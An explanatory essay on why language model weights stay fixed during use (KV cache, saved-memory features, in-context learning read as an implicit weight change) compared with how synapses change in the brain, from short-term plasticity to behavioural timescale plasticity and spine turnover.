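# Frozen weights in language models, changing synapses in brains, and what continuous weight updating would require

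## What stays fixed when a language model runs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The network's weights, also called parameters, are billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets the weights. Running the trained model, which engineers call inference, ordinarily does not change them, so they stay the same for as long as the model is in service. In a brain, the connections between nerve cells change as the person uses them, so there are no separate periods of learning and use.

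### Where the weights come from

At the start of training the weights are random numbers. Developers run text through the network, have it predict each next token, and compute a loss, a single number that is larger the worse the predictions were. Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down:

$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_i; x_i)$$

θ stands for all the weights, xᵢ for the batch of text at step i, and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L has one entry per weight and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it, scaled by the learning rate η, moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Working systems use refinements of this rule, such as the optimiser Adam, but each step still uses a batch of text to change the weights slightly.

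*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model with one trillion weights, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Several stages of post-training followed, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a high score. Safety training, which is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends, is also part of post-training and changes the same weights as the rest of training.

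### One function and its three terms

For the purpose of asking what changes, a running model comes down to one line:

output = f(input, state; weights)

The input is whatever has just arrived. The state is the set of temporary values that the model holds while working. The semicolon marks off the weights, which the function uses and does not alter. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefillShare*, write the same thing in the notation of engineers who run these systems:

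$$(y, \Delta C) = F_\theta(x, C_{\text{past}})$$

The model takes the current input x and the stored state C, and produces the next token y and a small addition to the state. People call a model frozen because this step does not produce new weights θ.

During a conversation, the input changes with every message and the state grows with every token, while the weights stay fixed. Context is the text the model can read while producing its next output: the conversation so far, plus any documents and instructions the developer has supplied. State is what the network computes from that text. If an operator deletes the state and runs the same text through the same weights, the same state comes back, apart from rounding errors. So when a model picks up a new notation or a user's preferences partway through a session (in-context learning), the context alone accounts for the improvement.

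### One token, step by step

Almost all current language models use a design called the transformer, which alternates two kinds of layers. Attention layers combine information from different positions in the text. Feedforward layers then process each position separately.

Suppose a user sends a prompt of a thousand tokens. In the first phase, prefill, the network processes the whole prompt. For each token, each attention layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights to produce three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value it mixes into the result. Because every token has to be compared with all its predecessors, the work grows with the square of the prompt's length, as *Building py-kvcache* (2026) sets out. At the top of the stack the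 network produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. (This draw is usually random to some degree, which is why the same question can get two different answers from exactly the same weights.)

The model then enters the decode phase, in which it generates one token at a time. At each step, the network takes the token just drawn as input, computes its query, key and value, compares the query with all the earlier keys, and produces new probabilities. To avoid recomputing the old keys and values for each new token, the software keeps them in memory, in the KV cache. Each step reads the entire cache and appends one key and one value per layer. The software overwrites the query and the other intermediate results, which have no further use.

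The cache is not small. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size in bytes as

$$2 \times L \times H \times D \times S \times b$$

for L layers, H key-value heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism), D numbers per head, S tokens and b bytes per number, with the 2 there because keys and values take up separate space. A typical model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, 8 such heads and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number that makes 320 KiB for every token, and about 40 GiB for a context of 128,000. The weights of the same model take up some 140 gigabytes at the same precision. A long conversation can therefore fill a cache more than a quarter the size of the model without altering a single weight.

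Serving software used to free the key-value cache's memory as soon as a reply was complete. Li and colleagues describe how many systems now keep the cache for a while and reuse it when another request opens with the same text, such as a long set of standing instructions. This reuse only saves time, although it looks a little like remembering. The network would have computed the same keys and values again, so the answer comes out the same.

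A cache is also specific to the weights that produced it, because two versions of a model with different weights compute different keys and values from the same prompt. When Woo and colleagues gave a specially trained version more and more of the original model's cache, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell and eventually collapsed. This is a problem for changing a model's weights in the middle of a conversation, since each change leaves the existing cache a little out of date.

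### How models change between versions

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers stop training, save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights at one moment), test that copy and release it. While it is in use, they may collect feedback, train a new version on it, test that version and replace the old one. No copy is trained while it is in use. Testing depends heavily on this, because a test result describes the product only as long as the product is the same as the copy that was tested.

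In October 2026, for example, the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 model after three weeks of extra training, which raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Developers can add new material by continuing to train a model from an existing checkpoint, and three weeks of extra training is much closer to that than to retraining the model on everything it already learned plus the new material. Full retraining is also possible, but *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the publication Transformer, makes the common overstatement that it is required.

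Users of a hosted service mostly cannot see these steps. A company can replace the model behind a familiar name overnight, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that there is little transparency about how often this happens. A chatbot that seems different from one day to the next may well have been changed, but not directly by anything the user typed. Telling a model that it did a good job has no effect on its weights, as Transformer points out.

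### Why a chatbot can recall a name

Many people's experience appears to contradict this. They tell ChatGPT their name in March, and it greets them by name in a new conversation in June.

The explanation is that the software around the model can save a note when a user shares a detail. When the user opens a new conversation, the software puts relevant notes into the context, and the model processes them along with the new message, much as if the user had typed them again. OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives a name, a favourite colour and dietary preferences as typical saved details, and states that information from past conversations "may be added to new ones". According to OpenAI's list of sources, the feature can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail.

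The note-taking has become more elaborate. According to OpenAI's own account in *Dreaming*, the version launched in April 2024 wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember a trip. Those notes became outdated. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that summarizes past chats. The 2026 version also revises entries as time passes, for example changing a planned July trip to Singapore into one the user took. Dreaming supplies context to the next conversation and, despite its name, does not change the network itself.

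Whether a fact is stored in a saved note or in the weights affects how easily it can be deleted. A user who wants to remove a fact from ChatGPT's memory can delete the saved note and the chat it came from. If the fact were in the weights, there would be no entry to delete, and according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody knows how to remove it reliably.

Conversations can still affect weights by one slower route. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the original announcement of the memory feature, OpenAI reserves the right to use what people type, including memories, to improve its models. A remark made today could therefore affect a later version, but only after it had been mixed with a great deal of other data in a separate training run and the new version had been tested.

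### The comparison with amnesia

Researchers often liken this condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison by noting that a transformer's knowledge is either in the present context or in the feedforward layers, which hold what the model learned before training ended. Nothing passes from the context into those layers. A follow-up, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), places the two at opposite ends of a scale of update frequency. The contents of attention change with every token and disappear with the context, while the feedforward weights never change. A transformer has nothing between these extremes, whereas a brain has processes at many speeds.

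People with anterograde amnesia can still learn some things, so comparing a language model to them overstates the model's ability to learn. The best-known patient, H.M., lost the ability to form new memories of events after brain surgery for epilepsy. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though each day he had no memory of having done the task before. In *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage*, Valtonen, Gregory and colleagues (2014) state the general finding that damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, impairs new memories for facts and events but spares the learning of simple movements.

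*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* questions how much H.M.'s improvement at tracing the star shows, because he received spoken instructions every time and so was using knowledge the experimenter had just given him. That is a good reason not to treat skill and knowledge as entirely separate, but it does not explain his improvement, since he had the instructions on the first day too. A language model with fixed weights and no saved notes, given the same instructions on three successive days, would start from exactly the same place on the third day as on the first.

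### Synapses and parameters

The brain's nearest counterpart to a weight is the strength of a synapse, the point where one nerve cell, or neuron, passes a signal to another. At most synapses, an electrical pulse in the first cell releases chemicals into a narrow gap, and receptors on the second cell respond to them. Activity can change a synapse's strength, which neuroscientists call synaptic plasticity.

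Counts of neurons and synapses in the human brain are rough. The familiar figure of 86 billion neurons comes from four male brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, finds that the existing data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion for the average. Synapses are even harder to count. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, cites one textbook estimate of about 100 trillion for the whole adult brain and another of about 150 trillion for the neocortex alone, which cannot both be right because the neocortex is only part of the brain. For comparison, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are used to process any one token. The company released the weights in July 2026. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that only some of the weights are used because the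 network sends each token through only 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks.

Dividing 100 trillion synapses by 2.8 trillion weights gives about 36 synapses per weight, but this ratio means very little because nobody knows how to convert one into the other. A weight is one number in a table, where its position determines what it connects, while a synapse is living tissue with its own chemistry. Nowinski needs 14 bytes just to record which terminals of which two neurons meet at a synapse, and that doesn't include how strong the connection is or how it responds to use.

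### Temporary and persistent updates

Several working methods change a model's weights during use. Their most important property is how long the change lasts. The system discards a temporary update when the input or session ends, so the next user gets the checkpoint that the developers tested. A persistent update stays in the model, so each later session starts with the changes from earlier ones. Continuous weight updating means making persistent updates during ordinary use, with no separate training phase between them.

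The word "memory" can obscure whether a model's weights change. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* uses it for any learning during deployment that persists beyond a single session. ChatGPT's saved notes fit that definition, even though they don't change any weights. Conversely, a model might change millions of its weights while working through a long document and retain nothing an hour later.

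Brains make lasting changes all the time, without a training phase or a tested copy to go back to. A language model that did the same would raise questions about what it would learn from, how it would keep what it already knew, and how much computing it would take. Another question is whether anyone would have good grounds to trust what the model became if it rewrote itself as quickly as a human nervous system does.

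## How synapses change, from milliseconds to years

Some changes in a synapse's strength vanish in under a second, and others outlast the molecules that first produced them. Nearly all the direct evidence for these timings comes from mice and rats, much of it from slices of brain tissue kept alive in a dish, because experimenters have to reach a particular cell with an electrode or a laser. Applying the timings to people is a reasonable extrapolation, since human synapses use the same receptors.

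The presynaptic neuron sends a signal across a synapse, and the postsynaptic neuron receives it. Each electrical pulse, or spike, lasts about a millisecond. Most of a neuron's input arrives on its dendrites, the branches that spread from the cell body.

### From milliseconds to minutes

When two spikes reach a synapse 50 milliseconds apart, the second often has a different effect from the first. The effect is larger (facilitation) if calcium left over from the first spike makes the presynaptic cell release more transmitter, and smaller (depression) if the first spike used up much of the transmitter that was ready for release. In *Optimal Stimulation Protocol in a Bistable Synaptic Consolidation Model*, Gastaldi, Muscinelli and Gerstner (2019) put the time scale of this short-term plasticity at hundreds of milliseconds. It causes no lasting change, so it resembles a language model's state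 more than its weights.

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity lasts longer. If the presynaptic cell repeatedly fires a few milliseconds before the postsynaptic cell, the synapse strengthens, and if the order is reversed, it weakens. This is a precise version of the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a connection grows stronger when one cell keeps helping to make another fire. *Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity*, a November 2025 review by Madar, Milstein and colleagues, gives several reasons to doubt that spike timing explains much of what a living animal learns. The change needs many pairings. In brain slices at the calcium levels of a real brain, pairing single spikes doesn't change the synapse, although pairing a spike with a short burst does. The events an animal has to connect are also usually seconds apart, while the rule only applies to spikes within tens of milliseconds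 of each other.

Long-term potentiation (LTP) is the best-known form of lasting synaptic strengthening. Half a century ago, its discoverers stimulated fibres in the hippocampus of anaesthetised rabbits with brief high-frequency trains and found that the synapses responded more strongly afterwards. In a brain slice, one second of stimulation at 100 pulses per second is enough to produce LTP.

Nicoll and Schulman (2023), in *Synaptic memory and CaMKII*, explain the trigger. The postsynaptic side has two kinds of receptor for the transmitter glutamate. AMPA receptors pass on the ordinary signal. NMDA receptors bind glutamate too, but at the cell's resting voltage a magnesium ion plugs their channel. The ion leaves only when the cell is already strongly excited, and then calcium flows in. An NMDA receptor therefore detects a coincidence between an active input and an excited receiving cell. The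 calcium activates an enzyme, CaMKII, and the synapse accumulates more AMPA receptors, so that the same amount of glutamate has a larger effect. Inactive synapses next door stay as they were. (The reverse change, long-term depression, weakens a synapse.)

### Keeping a change

By convention, the first hour of LTP is called early LTP and everything after it is late LTP. Late LTP is usually thought to require the cell to make new proteins. Nicoll and Schulman are not convinced. They point to two rigorously controlled but rarely cited studies that found no role for protein synthesis. Their review mainly covers the first hour because most of the evidence is from that period, although an hour is short for a phenomenon that neuroscientists use as their main cellular model of memory.

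People keep their memories through barbiturate overdoses and brain cooling that temporarily silence their neurons, so long-term memory must depend on something physical that persists without ongoing activity. But the proteins in a synapse wear out and the cell replaces them, so a strengthened synapse needs some way to stay strong as its parts change. Nicoll and Schulman propose that CaMKII also does this. The enzyme has twelve subunits, which can switch each other on and stay on after the calcium has gone, and active subunits might switch on the new ones that replace worn-out subunits. This is the least supported part of their account, and many earlier attempts to link the enzyme to the maintenance of LTP failed.

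Synaptic tagging is a hypothesis about which synapses keep their changes. Strong activity leaves a temporary chemical mark, the tag, which fades over about an hour. If another signal, such as dopamine, triggers protein production during that hour, the tagged synapse captures some of the new protein and its change becomes lasting. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, note that experiments on brain slices and on fear learning both fit the one-hour estimate. An exciting event could therefore preserve the memory of something dull from half an hour earlier.

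The spacing of repetitions also matters, even when the total stimulation is the same. Gastaldi and colleagues reproduce this effect with a model of two linked quantities, a synapse's strength and a slower consolidation variable, each of which can settle at a low or a high value. Stimulation raises the strength immediately, and the slow variable follows. If the stimulation stops too early, the slow variable is still low and pulls the strength back down. The model leaves out nearly all the chemistry, but it shows why a synapse can change in seconds and still need hours of well-timed repetition for the change to last.

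Over hours to days, synaptic scaling adjusts many synapses together. It weakens synapses in an overactive network and strengthens them in a quiet one, which keeps activity within a workable range. Simulations by Tetzlaff, Kolodziejski and colleagues (2013), reported in *Synaptic Scaling Enables Dynamically Distinct Short- and Long-Term Memory Formation*, suggested that scaling might also separate short-term from long-term memories. In their network, a slightly stronger learning signal pushed synapses over a threshold. Brief, unspecific stimulation, which represented sleep, later restored the synapses above the threshold, while those below it kept fading. Recalling a memory could also damage it, because recall excited some of its neurons more than others and scaling then weakened the connections between them. Researchers have also seen recall disrupt memories in animals.

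Some changes are large enough to see under a microscope. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex and hippocampus sit on dendritic spines, small knobs that grow, shrink, appear and disappear. A spine can change shape in seconds, according to the review *Cognitive synaptopathy*, and one group has followed spines in the cortex of a living mouse for up to a month. Strengthening a synapse generally enlarges its spine. The best evidence for changes that last a lifetime comes from *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories* (Yang, Pan and Gan, 2009), which tracked spines in mouse cortex. Learning produced new spines, most of which soon vanished, but a small fraction survived for months, as did most of the spines formed early in life. A mouse lives for only two or three years, and nobody has been able to check whether a human spine can last for eighty.

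### The three-factor rule

An animal usually finds out whether an action was worthwhile after the neurons that produced it have gone quiet. A synapse that is to learn from the outcome has to keep some record of having been active. The three-factor rule supplies one:

change in strength = learning rate × eligibility trace × gating signal

The eligibility trace is a short-lived chemical mark that activity leaves at a synapse. It does not alter the synapse's strength by itself. A gating signal that arrives before the mark has faded turns it into an actual change. Gerstner and colleagues write this as two equations:

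$$\frac{de}{dt} = \eta\, f(x)\, g(y) - \frac{e}{\tau} \qquad\qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = e\, M(t)$$

Here e is the trace, w the synapse's strength, x the presynaptic activity, y the state of the postsynaptic cell and M the gating signal. The trace grows when x and y coincide and decays with time constant τ. It includes the learning rate η, which is equivalent to multiplying by η afterwards. The synapse keeps its strength when M is zero, however active it has been, and weakens when M is negative.

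Glutamate supplies the presynaptic part of the trace, and voltage or calcium in the receiving cell supplies the postsynaptic part. The learning rate is a constant that represents how easily that kind of synapse changes. The gating signal typically comes from neuromodulators such as dopamine, noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine. A few groups of neurons release these over wide areas of the brain in response to surprise, novelty or a reward. Many experiments suggest that the dopamine signal tracks reward minus expected reward.

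Theorists predicted how long the trace should last before anyone had measured it well. Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who grabs a bottle on the third try. If the trace lasted much less than a second, the milk would come too late to strengthen any synapses. If it lasted ten seconds, the two failed attempts would get almost as much credit as the successful one. The trace should therefore last between 200 milliseconds and 2 seconds.

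The experiments they review partly support this prediction. In the striatum, a region that helps to select actions, one team used light to release glutamate onto single spines, made the cell fire, and then stimulated dopamine fibres. The spines grew if the dopamine came during the pairing or within about a second of its end. Dopamine had no effect if it came four seconds afterwards or two seconds before the pairing. In the cortex the traces lasted longer. Noradrenaline could still strengthen a synapse after five seconds but not ten, and serotonin could weaken one after two and a half. In the hippocampus, dopamine worked after a delay of a minute. The predicted duration was right for the striatum, the region it fits most naturally, but too short for the cortex and hippocampus.

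Gradient descent computes a separate correction for every weight, whereas a pulse of dopamine is closer to a single number sent to millions of synapses at once. Only the traces make its effect specific to particular synapses. Gerstner and colleagues also describe a version of the rule in which each neuron receives its own error signal, as something like gradient descent would require, but the evidence for this version is mostly theoretical.

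### One plateau potential, one place field

The fastest well-documented lasting change in a mammal's brain occurs in place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when the animal is in one particular spot, the cell's place field. Jeffrey Magee's laboratory recorded the voltage inside single neurons in the hippocampal region CA1 while mice, with their heads held still, ran laps on a treadmill with landmarks. Sometimes a neuron that had been silent went through a plateau potential, a surge of calcium-driven voltage in its dendrites that lasts 50 milliseconds or more. On the following laps, the neuron fired whenever the mouse came near the spot where the plateau potential had occurred. The experimenters could also produce this effect by injecting current into the neuron.

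A CA1 cell gets much of its input from neurons in the neighbouring region CA3, which have their own place fields and so become active one after another as the mouse runs. The plateau strengthened inputs that were active within a few seconds before or after it, including many that had done nothing to make the cell fire. In the recordings, place fields were wider when the mouse ran faster, as expected if the window is fixed in time, because a faster mouse covers more ground during it. In slices, pairing an input with a plateau five times roughly tripled the input's strength. The effect was still measurable when the input came almost four seconds before the plateau or two seconds after. The researchers named this behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity, or BTSP.

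Milstein, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, asked what a second plateau does to a cell that already has a place field. They induced plateaus at a new spot on a circular track of about 185 centimetres, 26 times in 24 neurons. In most cases the field moved, and the new one peaked on average about 20 centimetres from where the plateau had occurred. Inputs active near the new spot had become stronger, and those from the old field had become weaker. But the old field largely survived if the mouse had passed it more than four or five seconds before or after the plateau.

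Hebb's idea would suggest that the cell's own firing decided which inputs weakened. To test that, the team artificially excited eight silent cells during the plateaus, and every change was still a strengthening. They then stopped five place cells from firing in their old fields, and the old fields weakened anyway. What decided the direction was how strong each synapse already was, as in this equation:

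$$\frac{dW}{dt} = (W_{max} - W)\,k^{+}q^{+}(E \cdot I) \;-\; W\,k^{-}q^{-}(E \cdot I)$$

W is a synapse's strength, E its eligibility trace and I the signal from the plateau. The functions q⁺ and q⁻ govern strengthening and weakening, and k⁺ and k⁻ set their rates. A weak synapse can strengthen a lot but weaken only a little, and the reverse is true of a strong one, so repeated plateaus move the inputs towards a stable pattern and then stop changing them. The trace depends only on presynaptic activity, unlike in the standard three-factor rule.

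In *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity* (2023), Fan, Kim and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with light instead of electrodes. They stimulated chosen CA1 cells at one point of a virtual corridor over 20 runs, and the cells began to fire about 13 centimetres before that point. Inputs from CA2 and CA3 had strengthened, but the cells were no more excitable overall. The team found ten of the cells again a day later, and six still had this place field.

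People often describe BTSP as learning from a single event, and in the first recordings it took an average of 1.4 laps with natural plateaus and about five with artificial ones. Madar and colleagues point out that this repetition leaves it unclear how reliably one injection of current triggers a plateau. BTSP also doesn't explain every place cell. *Diverse calcium dynamics underlie place field formation in hippocampal CA1 pyramidal cells* notes that in a new environment many cells fire on the first pass through their fields, before any plateau could have formed those fields. BTSP does extend beyond places, since *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* reports plateau-like events that gave mouse neurons a lasting response to an odour. It is still unclear how far BTSP operates outside the hippocampus.

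The identity of the trace is also unsettled. The enzyme CaMKII has about the right timing. Chang, Nakahata and colleagues (2019), in *Mechanisms of Ca2+/calmodulin-dependent kinase II activation in single dendritic spines*, found that its response to a pulse of glutamate rises in a tenth of a second and decays over about three seconds. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, found that BTSP is severely impaired in mice with a mutation that speeds up the enzyme's signalling. But when Jain, Nakahata and colleagues (2024) induced BTSP at single spines, in *Dendritic, delayed, stochastic CaMKII activation in behavioural time scale plasticity*, the enzyme became active late and unpredictably, so it may be needed for a later step instead.

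### What "as fast as a human nervous system" could mean

Experience can alter a synapse within seconds, a step called induction. Stabilising that change takes from an hour to several days, or longer if one counts the gradual shift of memories from hippocampus to cortex. People learn slowly, however, if the measure is how much they retain.

The best-known figure comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer's *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986). Landauer used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a memory test minutes or days later. People who had read a passage, for example, could fill in its missing words better than people who had not. Landauer converted such differences into bits (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds) and divided by the time spent studying. The result was about two bits per second for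 very different kinds of material. At that rate, a person would take in about 115,000 bits, or 14 kilobytes, in sixteen waking hours and some three billion bits in seventy years. After allowing for forgetting, Landauer estimated that an adult's memory holds roughly a billion bits, or about 125 megabytes.

The estimate has obvious weaknesses. It counts only what was tested, so it misses anything else a reader remembers, such as the typeface or the weather. It largely leaves out motor skills and perceptual learning. It extends the rate from short, attentive laboratory sessions to whole lives, much of which people spend doing familiar things. It also measures useful information, which reveals little about how many synapses changed. A billion bits is one bit for every 100,000 synapses, using the common estimate of 100 trillion synapses, and Landauer speculated that this excess of hardware makes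 human recall so flexible.

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, instead added up what a person must know. They estimated that an adult's knowledge of a native language comes to about 12.5 million bits, nearly all of it word meanings. Spread over eighteen years, that is under 2,000 bits a day, less than 2 percent of Landauer's daily total. The two figures are compatible, since language is only part of what people learn, but either could be off by a factor of ten.

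One reason for the low rate is that only a small part of the brain changes at any moment. A synapse in CA1 changes only if it has been active recently and the receiving cell has a plateau. In *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP) provides content-addressable memory*, Wu and Maass (2025) use an experimental figure of 0.005, or one in 200, for the probability that a given cell has a plateau while the network stores an item. In their simulations, much higher probabilities made the stored traces grow larger as more items were added. Inhibition seems to keep plateaus rare in real circuits. When experimenters stimulate many CA1 cells at once, inhibition shuts the cells down and no place fields form. The conditions for change also vary by region. Dopamine helps strengthen synapses in the frontal cortex but has no comparable effect in the visual cortex. A step of ordinary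 gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts practically every weight in the network.

Synapses that change faster also lose old memories faster. In *Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model with behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity*, Li and Roxin (2023) calculated how quickly new learning overwrites old learning in a simplified network that follows the BTSP rule. Each new environment multiplies the trace of every earlier one by 1 − P − D, where P and D are the rates of strengthening and weakening. If both are 0.3, about 6 percent of the original trace remains after three more environments. Lower rates preserve more of the old traces but record each new environment more faintly. Using only a small fraction of the cells for each environment reduces the interference, and the hippocampus appears to do this.

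### Synapses that change on their own

Synapses also change when there is nothing to learn. In *Principles of Long-Term Dynamics of Dendritic Spines*, Yasumatsu, Matsuzaki and colleagues (2008) blocked activity-dependent plasticity in slices of hippocampus and found that the spines kept growing and shrinking. In *Impermanence of dendritic spines in live adult CA1 hippocampus*, Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer (2015) estimated that spines in the hippocampus of living mice last one to two weeks on average. At that rate, nearly all the connections they watched would be replaced within about six weeks. Spines in the cortex last much longer.

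The activity of place cells drifts too. In *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, Ziv, Burns and colleagues (2013) followed thousands of cells for weeks and found that only 15 to 25 percent of those active on one day were active on another. Neuroscience News' *Brain's Memory Maps Constantly Evolve to Capture Changing Experiences* summarises a study in which the activity of mice's place cells shifted a little on each visit to a familiar environment. BTSP accounted for these shifts better than Hebb's rule did, so some apparently spontaneous drift may be learning.

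The mice still knew where they were. The cells that reappeared kept the same place fields, and there were enough of them for Ziv and colleagues to work out an animal's position from their activity weeks later. A brain with this much redundancy can tolerate losing or gaining a few cells. Fan and colleagues saw no difference in how their mice ran or licked for water after the new place fields formed.

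Redundancy is probably only part of the explanation. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable population*, analysed recordings from the parietal cortex of mice repeating a task they had already learned. Much of the drift left the relevant information intact, but the rest would have made a fixed set of connections reading from those neurons steadily less accurate. Small daily adjustments to the connections would have been enough to compensate, and the team calculated that real synapses could make them. If that is right, the mouse behaves the same from week to week partly because its synapses keep changing.

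## Fast adaptation without changing weights or synapses

People and animals can change what they do after a single mistake or one spoken instruction. A language model can do something similar in the middle of a conversation without changing its weights. Much of this quick adjustment can happen through changes in state, which in a brain is the activity of its neurons. A deployed model and a living brain are much more alike in how they adapt over minutes than over months.

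### How examples in a prompt change the next prediction

Given the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", a capable model continues with "slow" without being told that the task is to give opposites. Given only the word "fast", the same weights would produce something else. The outputs differ because, at the last arrow, the model's attention query matches keys from the earlier pairs, and values computed from those pairs enter the calculation of the next token.

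Researchers have traced parts of this process to particular attention heads, the parallel copies of the attention mechanism in each layer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the context. If the text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head makes B more likely. A head in an earlier layer first adds a record of the previous token to each token. The induction head can then use the current A to find the token that followed A last time, and copy it. Because the head looks for matches in the context, this works even for random sequences that were not in the training data.

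The model cannot produce "slow" by copying, because the word appears nowhere in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified the heads with the largest causal effect on tasks such as forming plurals and naming capital cities. These heads attended most to the answers in the example pairs. Their combined output is a vector that represents the task, and adding it to the model's state while it processes unrelated text can make the model perform the task. Some, but not all, of these heads were also induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), which covers models of up to 6.9 billion weights, likewise treats the two kinds of head as distinct but correlated.

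Researchers disagree about whether this is learning. Training may already have taught the model to give opposites, so that the examples only select an ability it has. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence. Min and colleagues found that replacing the labels in a prompt's examples with random ones harmed performance surprisingly little, which suggests that the examples select an existing ability. Wei and colleagues later found that larger models do pick up deliberately switched labels, which is hard to explain by selection alone. Both processes probably occur, in proportions that depend on the model and the task.

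### A prompt as an imaginary weight change

The main result of Dherin and colleagues is about a single transformer block, an attention layer followed by a feedforward network. They show that the block's output with a context is exactly the same as its output without the context but with slightly different weights.

Let A(x) be the attention layer's output for a token x on its own, and A(C, x) its output when the context C comes before x. Let W be the first weight matrix of the feedforward network. The change in W that replaces the context is

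$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,[A(C,x) - A(x)]\;A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}}$$

The derivation is short. The feedforward network begins by multiplying whatever it receives by W. With the context, that gives W A(C, x). To get the same result without the context, the new matrix has to satisfy

$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(C,x), \quad\text{so}\quad \Delta W\,A(x) = W\,[A(C,x) - A(x)]$$

Multiplying the formula for ΔW by A(x) gives exactly this, because A(x)ᵀA(x) equals ‖A(x)‖² and cancels the denominator. The rest of the feedforward network then receives the same numbers as before and produces the same output. (The formula fails only if A(x) is zero.)

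For example, let W be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, A(x) = (2, 0) and A(C, x) = (2, 1), so the context adds (0, 1). The formula gives a ΔW whose only non-zero entry is ½, in the lower left corner. Multiplying ΔW by (2, 0) gives the missing (0, 1).

ΔW is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. If W has a thousand rows and a thousand columns, two thousand numbers are enough to specify a change to all its million entries. Of all the matrices that satisfy the equation, ΔW has the smallest sum of squared entries. Adding it to W doesn't change the output for any input at right angles to A(x).

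Real transformer blocks also add a layer's input back to its output, so the equivalence requires changing a second set of numbers, the biases. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every position in the text and to the usual form of normalisation. Many current models have no such biases, and Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, found other places in the network to put the second change. They tested their version on Google's Gemma 3 with a prompt that asked for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. When they removed the prompt and changed the weights instead, using 32-bit numbers, the altered model chose the same token as the original at every step. With less precise 16-bit numbers, it agreed on 87.5 percent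 of tokens, and a more stable calculation raised that to 100 percent.

W is the same before, during and after the conversation, so a prompt does not rewrite the model, even temporarily. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the hardware never computes ΔW in ordinary use.

The equivalence also holds only for a given input. Because A(x) appears in the formula, each new token needs its own ΔW, and Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute the changes for every token the model generated. A persistent update would have to work for future questions too. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) tried to make one by fitting a single change to many of these one-token changes. With the fitted change and no instruction, a small Gemma model could add or multiply lists of numbers as accurately as it could with the instruction. But its accuracy at naming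 capitals fell from 79 percent with the instruction to 48 percent with the fitted change. The model also recalled invented facts much less reliably when a question's form differed from those used in the fitting.

Dherin and colleagues also describe in-context learning as a kind of gradient descent. Each token added to the context changes the implicit weights, and each change can be written as a gradient step on some loss. They acknowledge that this is partly algebra, because for any change G, one can define a loss whose gradient points opposite to G, which makes G a gradient step. The description therefore also fits nonsense prompts and untrained networks with random weights, where nothing useful is learned.

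Their experiments are better evidence of a real resemblance. When a network had to infer a linear rule from examples, the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as gradient steps on those examples and reduced the error in a similar way. When the team replaced attention with a recurrent layer of comparable size, the updates did not stabilize as the context grew. Inferring a linear rule is much simpler than modeling language, though. Goldwaser and colleagues also caution that being able to rewrite a context as a weight change does not show that the transformer runs any such learning procedure.

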